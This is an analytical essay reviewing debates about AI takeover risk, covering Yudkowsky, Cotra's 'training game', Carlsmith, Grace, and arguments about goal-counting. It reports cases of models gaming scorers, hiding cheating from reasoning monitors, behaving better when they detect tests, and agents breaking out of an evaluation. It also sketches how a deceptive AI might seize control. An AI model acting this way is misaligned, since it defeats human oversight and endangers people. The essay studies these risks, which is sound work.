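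Point 21 explains why the problem should get worse as a system improves. If a system believes that a bridge can hold fifty tonnes when it can hold only five, it will make a visible mistake that training will correct. But if its goal is to make the bridge's traffic counter go up, whether or not anyone gets across, it will behave perfectly until it learns to tamper with the counter. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* gives a similar example, in which a cleaning robot that has to make sure it sees no mess closes its eye.

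Christiano accepts much of this, including that training a system to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that many different motives would produce good behaviour in training. But he thinks evolution is a weak analogy because nobody was steering it, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people were far more capable than they are today. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who agreed with most of Christiano's reply, wasn't sure how such a programme would turn out.

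Christiano also denies that AI systems have to go from low intelligence to high in one leap, because developers can keep training them as they gradually improve. He expects the first very powerful systems to learn many small tasks and combine them in large projects, so nobody needs to practise building nanotechnology. Shah read Yudkowsky's point 11 as a dilemma that this doesn't quite answer: a system trained on small tasks is either too weak for a large project or has learned a general intelligence that makes the project dangerous.

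Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the way each person develops values is a better analogy. Evolution built the brain's reward circuits, and those circuits then shaped each person's values through learning. He considers the second process much closer to AI training, and it has happened billions of times. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world and not just about its own sensations, but this process does that in people. For example, physicists still love their families after they learn that people are made of particles.

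A reply to Turner granted this but argued that developers have the harder task of choosing what a system will care about, and that the human case doesn't show anyone can do that. Turner pointed out that human values are fairly predictable, since no parent worries that a child will grow up to care mainly about door hinges. But predicting what a known process will produce is easier than designing one that produces what you want.

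Turner also rejects the assumption that a reward should describe the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat shapes the dog's habits without describing the trainer's goal. On this view, it hardly matters that no reward signal would be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, because developers don't want it to maximise one. They still have to find out which rewards produce which values, and Turner admits nobody knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligent system.

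His answer to point 21 is that a system can protect its own goals. If it comes to care about bananas early in training, it has a reason to steer its later training to keep caring about them, because otherwise there will be fewer bananas. Turner calls this a reasonably strong case but not an airtight one. The same reasoning applies to a bad goal, so it implies that early training matters more but doesn't show that early training will go well.

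Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another argument against the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its alignment doesn't keep up with, as human technology jumped ahead of human evolution. Pope attributes the human jump to culture. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once culture could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genes changed.

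AI developers don't waste learning like this. They never run a billion steps of training, delete the result, and change one setting before starting again. Pope therefore thinks there is no comparable waste for a clever AI system to eliminate. He compares the argument from evolution to fearing that your car will explode because another company's cars did, when that company used landmines as hubcaps.

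He adds that each person learns from the beginning in their own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs than like one group moved into a new environment. He does think AI progress could speed up suddenly once AI systems do much of the research or collect their own training data, but he expects alignment methods to keep working if it does. He lists eight such methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and doesn't expect any two of them to clash catastrophically.

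*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out nearly every argument from history, because few past cases share exactly the same mechanism as AI. After Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, another critic argued that its account of evolution was misleading. For example, not everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, since young songbirds learn their songs from adults.

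Pope's essay is most effective against the idea of a sudden jump. It is weaker against point 16, because Christiano and Turner also think that a system can do well in training without wanting what its developers want. The main dispute is over point 21. Pope's eleven advances were mostly ways to train models more cheaply or reliably. Alignment methods kept working after such changes, but this is weak evidence that they would work on a system clever enough to deceive its trainers. Without the evolution analogy, though, Yudkowsky has only the abstract argument about beliefs and goals to show that alignment must fall behind capabilities.

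### Interpretability and written reasoning

In point 25, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows what is going on inside the huge tables of numbers that make up a neural network. In point 26, he says that knowing wouldn't be enough. If developers found that a medium-strength system was planning to kill them, that knowledge wouldn't let them build a stronger one that wasn't, and a competitor might run a dangerous system two years later. In point 27, he argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts will remove some of those thoughts and make others harder to detect.

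Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the field. He agrees that the problem looks hard and says he might be sympathetic if Yudkowsky held his view with moderate confidence. More generally, he complains that Yudkowsky gives up on a technique after finding a flaw in one way of using it, although future researchers can choose other ways.

MIRI still defended point 25 in 2025, by quoting specialists. Leo Gao of OpenAI had said in 2024 that researchers don't understand how neural networks work. Neel Nanda, who led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had called it "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from progress in the field that researchers had the problem under control. These are strong statements from people with an interest in sounding successful, but how little researchers knew in 2024 doesn't show how much they could learn.

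Developers have also gained a source of evidence that Yudkowsky's list doesn't cover. Many newer models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so people or other AI systems can read it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a weaker model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the stronger model's actions. When they then penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

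Point 27 predicts this result quite well. But the researchers obtained it from a system that couldn't hurt them, and they learned from it not to train against the reasoning they wanted to monitor. Christiano had said this kind of early lesson was possible.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning will therefore miss some of what a model does, even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

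MIRI gives an earlier example of deception. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a model that they had given secret instructions in training. The model kept the instructions secret during tests and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. MIRI expects later systems to be much better at this, and worries that people who see the clumsy attempts will decide that the behaviour is harmless. The experiment shows that a model can deceive its testers once someone has trained it to, but not how often a model would start doing so by itself.

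### Whether anyone can slow down

In point 4, Yudkowsky says people can't simply decide not to build AGI. Even if all the powerful developers held back, he thinks they would only gain time, because weaker ones would catch up as chips and methods improved. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

Christiano agrees that this would be hard, since countries have often failed to cooperate even when the danger was obvious and they had less temptation to cheat. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and the pandemic made him less confident. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that some governments, such as Taiwan's, handled the pandemic quite competently while others did badly, so helping governments prepare may make a big difference.

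By 2025, in *The Problem*, MIRI was calling for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until it can be made safe, and for an "off switch" that governments could prepare straight away. Governments would track the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes that governments that don't accept the whole argument will still want the switch for smaller emergencies.

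MIRI could cite some support. The three most cited living AI scientists had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and US senators had held a forum on guarding against doomsday scenarios. But OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. The head of the team said the company had given it far too few resources.

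MIRI wants much more than warnings and promises. It says that when a cautious company stops, this does nothing to hold back an incautious one, and that action by the US and a few close allies would not be enough either. By this standard, a pause at a single company or an unenforceable agreement would do little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument.

Others would settle for a shorter delay. Shlegeris thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if the world had three years with AI systems of roughly human ability before far stronger ones appeared, partly because those systems could help with safety work. He therefore thinks a delay of a year or two could help a great deal. Yudkowsky doubts that two extra years would save Anthropic's plans, and a MIRI staff member argued in the same discussion that people who count on a period of roughly human-level AI are too confident about what it would be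 like. Whether developers and governments can slow down enough therefore depends on the technical argument as well as on politics.

### The author and his field

In the last part of the list, Yudkowsky says that most safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. In point 41 he says that reading the list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because the test is whether they could have written it unprompted. He takes it as a bad sign that nobody else had done so.

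Christiano agrees that few researchers work on the most important problems, but he rejects the test. He thinks the list mainly collects older points for teaching or persuasion, so other researchers had little reason to write it. He cites an earlier report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the list's twenty or so technical ones. About half of them overlap. He also says that MIRI's failure to design a corrigible AI is weak evidence that nobody can, because the institute would probably fail at most problems that established sciences routinely solve.

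Christiano then asks for predictions. Yudkowsky seems to feel that the previous twenty years support his way of thinking. If so, Christiano argues, Yudkowsky should be able to forecast some things better than people who don't share it. Christiano offers to make competing forecasts, and recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson.

One commenter asked why an expert couldn't have sound intuitions that he was unable to explain. He might, but readers would then need another reason to trust him, most obviously a record of good predictions. Bensinger quotes a defence of Yudkowsky based on the idea that many different paths can lead to the same outcome, so a person can be confident about the outcome without knowing which path the world will take. This is a fair defence, but it gives people who doubt the outcome no earlier predictions to check.

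### The texts that came after it

Bensinger's ten points from 2023 keep the claims that AGI would quickly outperform people and that nobody can see inside it or aim it properly. They drop the story about tiny machines and mention the pivotal act only in passing, as a task that saves the world. He adds sections on how soon AGI might arrive and on how often complicated software goes wrong even when nobody is working against it.

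Bensinger also explains the danger differently. He thinks that if you picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed in copying a human brain onto a computer and running it fast, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because such plans work better if they also gather resources and remove possible threats. In his view, the danger is in the plan, whether or not the machine that found it is conscious or resents people. His next claim, which Turner and Pope deny, is harder to accept. He says that current methods are on track to produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of brilliant and well-meaning people.

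MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and posted it to LessWrong on 5 August. It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that superintelligence will pursue goals, that these will probably be the wrong goals, that pursuing them would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent this. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

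It keeps the single critical try and the analogy with evolution, now illustrated with junk food. The main new example is Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. The ban replaces the pivotal act, which makes the text much easier to show to a politician, because it no longer suggests that a private company should seize enough power to stop all the others.

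It also answers an objection from economics, that a superintelligence would keep people around because even a superior partner gains from trade. It gives horses as a counterexample, since people in a sense stopped trading with them once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

Shlegeris objected to a sentence claiming that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. He said this was false of chess, mathematics and writing essays, and nearly true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating top professionals. A defender of the text admitted that the sentence was hyperbolic and suggested saying that people usually can't compete after "a handful of years". Shlegeris replied that this would change the argument, because during those years the world would be full of AI systems about as capable as humans, and people would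 have to deal with stronger systems in quite different circumstances.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI says it wrote *The Problem* independently of the book, though the book's title appears in *The Problem* almost word for word. The book keeps the list's arguments about evolution, the single try and the opacity of neural networks. When Soares discussed the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the questions still included how much human evolution can tell us about AI. The book replaces the numbered points, and the complaints that only Yudkowsky could write them, with parables and a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control. Like *The Problem*, it calls for an international ban.

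Critical reviewers disputed many of the same points as before. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the case for having only one try relies on a very sudden rise in AI abilities, which the book does little to defend. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, also objected to the assumption of a sudden rise and to the evolution analogy, and was disappointed that the book hadn't engaged more with criticism of the older arguments.

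MacAskill also objected that the book moves too quickly from AI systems with imperfect goals to AI systems that would kill everyone. In *The Problem*, MIRI answers that a superintelligence would want the resources people live on, and would treat people as builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. But builders don't care about crabgrass at all, and an AI that cared about people imperfectly might treat them quite differently. The example doesn't show whether developers are likely to get an AI that cares imperfectly or one that doesn't care at all.

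## Arguments that takeover is the default outcome

Yudkowsky argues that developers will fail to keep control of a powerful AI even if they try hard. Cotra, writing six weeks later, argues more narrowly that takeover is likely if they make only ordinary efforts to keep control. She calls this the default. In the same sense, a doctor might call death the default outcome of an infection that kills most untreated people, while expecting nearly all of her own patients to live.

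Cotra's conclusion, that takeover is more likely than not, depends on three assumptions:

- Companies race. They train the most powerful models they can, and they don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks keeps working as companies scale it up. They train one large network on many kinds of work, largely by having people rate what it does, and eventually it can do scientific research on its own.
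- Companies make what she calls a naive safety effort. They work hard on everyday problems such as prejudiced speech, but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

She finds the assumption about human feedback plausible and adopts the other two without claiming they are true. In her experience, conversations about takeover tend to turn to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to establish what would happen if they did nothing special.

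The claim is much stronger without the three assumptions. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that all three will hold, and that takeover is 70 percent likely if they do and 5 percent likely otherwise. Your overall estimate is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 5, or 24.5 percent. You would agree with Cotra that takeover is the default under those assumptions but still expect it not to happen.

Cotra's argument also depends on what counts as an ordinary effort. She includes hiring better raters, writing clearer instructions, asking a model to explain its choices, and penalising any bad behaviour that researchers find. She doesn't include training a model on feedback about its internal computation, or advanced ways of using AI to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. A company that relies heavily on such methods falls outside her scenario, so if it never suffers a takeover,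 that doesn't show she was wrong about companies that do less.

Other writers attach different conditions. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky also assumes that today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough systems. MIRI talks about default outcomes too, partly because it doubts that anyone can predict much about a period of roughly human-level AI.

### Cotra's training game

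Cotra presents her argument as a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex to predict text and video, and then to imitate people working at a computer. After that it sets Alex tasks, such as writing software or giving business advice, and scores the results. Training adjusts the network so that behaviour with a high score, called the reward, becomes more likely.

Alex would come to understand its training process very well. Magma wants it to automate research, including machine learning research, so it has to know how companies train models like itself. It also sees a lot of evidence about what its raters like. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect grades.

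Once Alex knows this much, honesty lowers its reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding any evidence that the earth goes round the sun. Modern raters make mistakes too. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers and are wrong about 50 of the questions. An honest model that knows all the answers gets 950 approved, while a model that tells the raters what they already believe gets all 1,000. If Magma hires better raters who are wrong about only ten questions, the honest model gets 990, still fewer than 1,000. Honesty can at best earn Alex the same reward, and only if the raters make no mistakes that Alex can spot.

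Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Ordinary safety methods change which behaviour is rewarded, but they don't remove the incentive to play the game. If Magma sets up situations in which lying seems advantageous, and then penalises Alex for lying, Alex has a reason to work out which situations are tests.

In the laboratory this does limited damage, just as baristas who are friendlier for tips and students who flatter their teachers don't endanger civilisation. The danger comes when Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and tells them to do research. The copies design better chips and training methods, which soon lead to more and smarter copies. Cotra compares the researchers who try to follow their work to someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened until 2022. The researchers can still see whether profits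 are rising, but they can't judge most individual decisions.

At that point Alex can get more reward by taking control than by pleasing people. People can't give it the maximum all the time, because training works only if better results get more reward. Its actions would depend on what it has learned to care about. If it cares about a number in a datacentre, it could seize the datacentre and change the number. If it cares about people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing it does good work, it could control everything they see.

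Cotra points out that all of this could happen without training going wrong in the usual sense, since Alex would be applying its old skills in new surroundings. Larger models tend to be better at applying skills in new settings, so she expects the risk, unlike most everyday safety problems, to grow as models improve.

Alex might also end up with aims that have little to do with reward, but Cotra thinks this would hardly help, because people would still be retraining Alex to suit themselves, and most aims are easier to pursue without being retrained. Even if training had given Alex a real wish to help people, acting on it openly would have lost points whenever the raters were mistaken, so a helpful Alex would have learned to behave just like an Alex with some other aim. She doesn't expect moral scruples to prevent a rebellion either, because humans under the complete control of strangers wouldn't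 have to be psychopaths to rebel.

If Magma catches a failed attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait until nobody can stop it.

The step from pleasing raters to seeking permanent control is the weakest. Cotra describes training as maximising reward only up to the end of the current episode, meaning one run at a task. A model that had learned exactly that goal would not act to secure high rewards next year. It would have reason to seize control only if it could do so before the episode ended, or if it had picked up a longer-term aim in training. Cotra also distinguishes between a strategy that would earn more reward and one that training would find. She believes the training game is both, but the raters' mistakes show only that it would earn more.

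### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Joe Carlsmith, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, had already tried to estimate the probability of several things that Cotra assumes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. He gives a probability for each of six premises about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true.

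| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
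| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40 percent, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and laws, public anger and fear for their own safety to discourage people from using systems they don't trust. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of everyone losing control. He published these numbers in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

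The total is sensitive to the two premises at 40 percent. Raising both to 80 percent brings it to 20.6 percent, and lowering both to 20 percent brings it to 1.3 percent. Two people who agree about the other four premises can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of sixteen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, he got totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

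He also warns that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 80 percent likely, or easy, in which case each is 20 percent likely. Each premise is 50 percent likely on average, so someone who forgets to assume that the earlier ones are true will multiply the three averages and get 12.5 percent. The correct figure is 26 percent, because in the hard case all three are likely to be true together.

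Splitting an argument into more steps can lower the final probability, since people rarely give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith therefore rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is a poor check, because he was already used to his first set of numbers. He also says that the product leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as systems that someone builds out of curiosity, without a strong reason to build them.

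If you assume premises 1 and 2, as Cotra more or less does, Carlsmith's original numbers give about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while Cotra puts takeover above 50 percent. The two estimates rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith allows for people heeding warnings, refusing to use dubious systems or fixing them in time, while Cotra assumes most of this won't happen. To find out how far they disagree, you would need Carlsmith's probability under Cotra's assumptions.

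Later writers adapted his list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to his premises but treats situational awareness as a separate precondition. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Cotra's training game depends on this kind of knowledge.

### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) about six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, looking for gaps in the general argument. She breaks the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will have goals, the goals will be bad, and such systems will be able to overpower people. She thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled, but doesn't know how.

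Grace objects to the claim about goals because a system can push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. An ordinary thermostat keeps your room at 68 degrees by turning on the heating, though a very determined one might buy research and build a mining empire to do it. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it's in the hallway, which tidies your house reliably and never thinks about improving itself. If single-minded systems cause trouble, she argues, customers will prefer ones more like this robot. An AI that runs Walmart could plan and forecast like a good manager and, like the manager, wouldn't build nanotechnology to control shoppers.

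Cotra would presumably reply that the companies she describes deliberately train their AI systems for long-range planning and surprising solutions, because they want scientific breakthroughs. Grace's point therefore applies mainly to the rest of the economy, but a single company that trains AI this way might be enough for a takeover.

Grace argues that an AI's goals needn't match your values exactly to avoid being bad. Other people's values don't match yours either, and your own may change after you think for longer. She also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future designed without one ingredient of human values, such as boredom, might consist of the same perfect moment repeated for ever. She compares such an omission to forgetting the nose when you draw a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never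 do. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

This is a good answer to people who thought programmers would have to write out human values by hand. It doesn't answer Cotra, who expects Alex to know exactly what people value and to use that knowledge to please them. Grace concedes that her argument fails if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share its makers' values.

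She adds that a system without long-term goals has little reason to take over the universe. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game won't use the time to save up for better chess lessons. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may see little profit in training machines to do it. This point is relevant to the gap in Cotra's argument about the end of an episode.

Grace disputes the claim that AI could overpower people, arguing that cleverness alone achieves much less than people imagine. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because they benefit from what millions of other people worked out. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them.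 People with an IQ of 130 earn only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

A single Alex would have the same problem, but Cotra describes millions of copies that work together and share what they learn. Grace grants that an entity the size of a society could achieve what a society achieves, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. She still objects that if people own the systems, keep the profits and deny them legal rights, the systems can do brilliant work without gaining much power, at least for some time. She also thinks people with good AI tools might keep up with independent AI systems at large, slow tasks, and that customers will pay extra for something they can trust.

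Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, go through Grace's points one by one, arguing that earlier work already answers some of them and that slight changes to the original argument would answer the others. This is a fair way to defend a conclusion, but it makes the argument harder to criticize, since a critic can answer only the version that somebody has written. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* is easier to challenge, because it considers all three claims likely and says that giving up any one of them would change the overall estimate of the risk.

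### The dispute about counting goals

One popular way to judge how likely training is to produce an AI that only pretends to be aligned is to count the goals it could end up with. Only a few goals would make an AI do what its developers want for the right reasons, while an enormous number would give it a reason to pretend. Training is therefore likely to produce a pretender unless something favours the good goals. Carlsmith calls such AIs schemers and discussed this argument at length in a later report.

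Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. They describe a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using the answers to 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of rules that get those 992 right, whatever they do with the rest, has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them are useless. Yet the network learned a rule that also worked on sums outside its training data.

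Networks can represent the useless rules. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The internal settings of these bad networks are often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, the ordinary network got 98.5 percent of the new examples right, although its settings were surrounded by those of bad networks.

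Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to favour any. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50 percent chance. A coin does land heads half the time, but that's because people make coins to behave that way.

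They also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its habits. In their view, a goal is something people attribute to a system after watching its behavior. People say a frog aims at flies, for example, though it would snap equally well at any small black dot. If so, there is no set of hidden goals from which an AI's goal could be drawn. They therefore put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

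Alex Turner, posting as turntrout, attacked counting arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". He worried that people in Washington were asking for policies based on bad arguments.

The main reply in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is that goals should not all count equally. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, weights them by simplicity, because many more settings of a network produce a simple rule than a complicated one. This explains why networks learn to add. Steven Byrnes argued that systems that only pretend to be aligned can still get the most weight. He compared specifying a goal to writing a line of text. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and a system with the shorter line would take its goal from whatever was left in the next part of the computer's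 memory, which could be anything, such as aardvarks.

One reader questioned whether this matched what happens in practice, citing a video game in which a program learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training rounds, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those rounds. Byrnes answered that the program was too simple to pretend, whereas a system that can plan its own deception can pass any training test whatever its goal, so the tests no longer rule out bad goals. He conceded that deception is somewhat less likely because it takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its false story.

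Belrose and Pope refute the version of the argument in which every goal is equally likely, but their own figure of 0.1 percent doesn't follow from that. If counting provides no evidence, it can't supply an estimate, and their other reasons, such as the idea that networks tend towards behaviour that changes only gradually, are too sketchy to justify near certainty. Anyone who still uses the argument now has to say what training favours. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, includes a proviso to that effect: bad goals are more likely only if there is no strong reason to expect good ones.

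Only part of Cotra's argument relies on counting possible goals. She argues that wanting to help people is one of many goals that would fit how Alex, her hypothetical AI, behaves in training. Her claim that pleasing raters earns more reward than honesty doesn't depend on how many goals there are.

### Whether alignment happens by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth used "default" to describe a hopeful outcome. He suggested that a system that learns enough about the world might also learn human values, while researchers just kept using whatever works. He gave this about a 10 percent chance.

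By 2025 some researchers thought they could see AI systems coming to do what people intend. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga says he is fairly, though not fully, convinced of this. He finds the models very nice and a little naive, like extremely clever twelve-year-olds, whereas the classic story predicts ruthless machines that exploit every flaw in their instructions.

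Hubinger agrees with much of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He thinks it would be a close choice whether to have the future follow the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person. But he doesn't think this shows the hard part is over. He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect. He worries more about systems whose work people can't check, and about training that rewards success at long tasks.

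A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that models have a "benign prior", a tendency to behave well, before reinforcement learning starts. In the commenter's view, reinforcement learning selects only slightly for ruthless behaviour, so it would take an enormous amount to overcome that tendency. The commenter also disputes that researchers have learned little about the hard part of alignment, since they have now seen that an intelligent system needn't be ruthless. Optimists add that a new model is unlikely to become so powerful overnight that its makers can't learn from their mistakes.

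Alex, the hypothetical model in Cotra's essay, also starts by imitating people, so Cotra and the optimists disagree about how far later training will move it. That depends on how much of this training there is and what it rewards. The good behaviour of today's models is reassuring about the current mix of imitation and later training, but companies can change that mix. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith examines the further worry that training leaves models with strange, inhuman drives that happen to work well until conditions change. A model with such drives might still be safe, as a guide dog is safe without having human values.

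*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that data could prove wrong. A milder form of this objection applies to Cotra. She predicted that researchers would find bad behaviour, train it away, and find less of it over time, whether the models were becoming safer or only better at recognising tests. But she also made claims that researchers could check on much weaker systems.

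### What recent models have done

One of these claims is that models will knowingly go against what people want to score better. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this. When METR asked it to make a program run faster, it tampered with the software that measured the speed. METR then asked whether it had done what the user intended, and it said no ten times out of ten. This fits Cotra's description closely, except that o3 made little effort to hide what it had done. The finding also counts against the idea that models cheat only because they misunderstand the task.

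Cotra's claim about penalties is harder to test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported training o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, after which its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model was also more likely to remark that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it thought so. The training may have made it more honest, more careful around testers, or some of each, which is the sort of ambiguity Cotra expected.

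The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, after exchanging messages that their isolation was supposed to prevent. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

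This bears directly on the training game, because the agents crossed a boundary that their developers wanted them to respect and were focused on how people would score them. It is also hard to reconcile with agarriga's picture of naive twelve-year-olds and with Grace's suggestion that AI systems would rarely do anything shocking. Copies of a model worked together on an attack, rather than on research as companies had expected.

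But the evaluation was about breaking into computers, so the agents' readiness to break into another one is weaker evidence about how a model would behave when doing office work. Their interest in the scorer also doesn't show that they wanted to control it permanently. They might have learned a habit of studying whatever marks their work, with no plans beyond the current test. They also didn't wait until nobody could stop them, as a patient schemer would.

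Developers have rated the danger as low. In its risk reports on models it released in 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from a model's own misaligned actions as very low but not negligible. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it wrote these reports before the Hugging Face incident. The ratings also depend partly on how much damage a model could do and how closely people watch it, so a low rating doesn't show that the model has good goals. It is also weak evidence about the model's successors.

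Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also describes "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately try to create misalignment so that they can study it, as biologists study fruit flies. The amount of effort it takes to make a model deceive people suggests how common deception will be elsewhere, including in products. These experiments can also test whether a fix works on misalignment that researchers created, though the same fix might work differently on misalignment that developed in ordinary training.

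None of this evidence tests the last step of Cotra's argument, that a system which games its scores would seize permanent control once it could. Researchers can't give a model a real chance to overthrow humanity. They can stage a fake one, but a clever model might wait for evidence too difficult to fake. Christiano's example was somebody factoring an extremely large number. A model could behave perfectly until it saw the factors, and its developers would have no reason to expect its behavior to change.

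## Reply posts and what link counts show about them

Many of the objections to the three essays first appeared in comments or in reply posts, which are separate posts written mainly to answer, correct or assess another post. *AGI Ruin* drew an unusually wide range of reply posts, which differ in how much of the essay's list they cover and how closely they follow it.

### The forms of reply

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list with a list of agreements and disagreements. He put his claims in his own order and numbered them separately, so readers can quickly see what he thinks but have to work out which of Yudkowsky's points he is answering. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, took Disagreement 15 to be about Yudkowsky's point 11 and suspected that Christiano had misread that point, though he wasn't confident.

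The agreements were useful too. One commenter wasn't reassured by Christiano's arguments about gradual progress, expecting that only a couple of years might pass between everyone talking about a new kind of AI and that AI being able to destroy the world. Another commenter quoted Agreement 8, where Christiano says that AI will probably go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably in years rather than decades, and possibly in months. Christiano's view was closer to the first commenter's than the first commenter had thought.

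In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's points in order and wrote his reaction under each. Several reactions are little more than "Yes, obviously". Point 4, about whether people could decide not to build AGI, gets several paragraphs because he doubted that five more groups would catch up with the leader within two years. This point-by-point format lets readers see exactly where he hesitated, but it made the post very long, so he put his conclusions at the top, where he thought people would read them.

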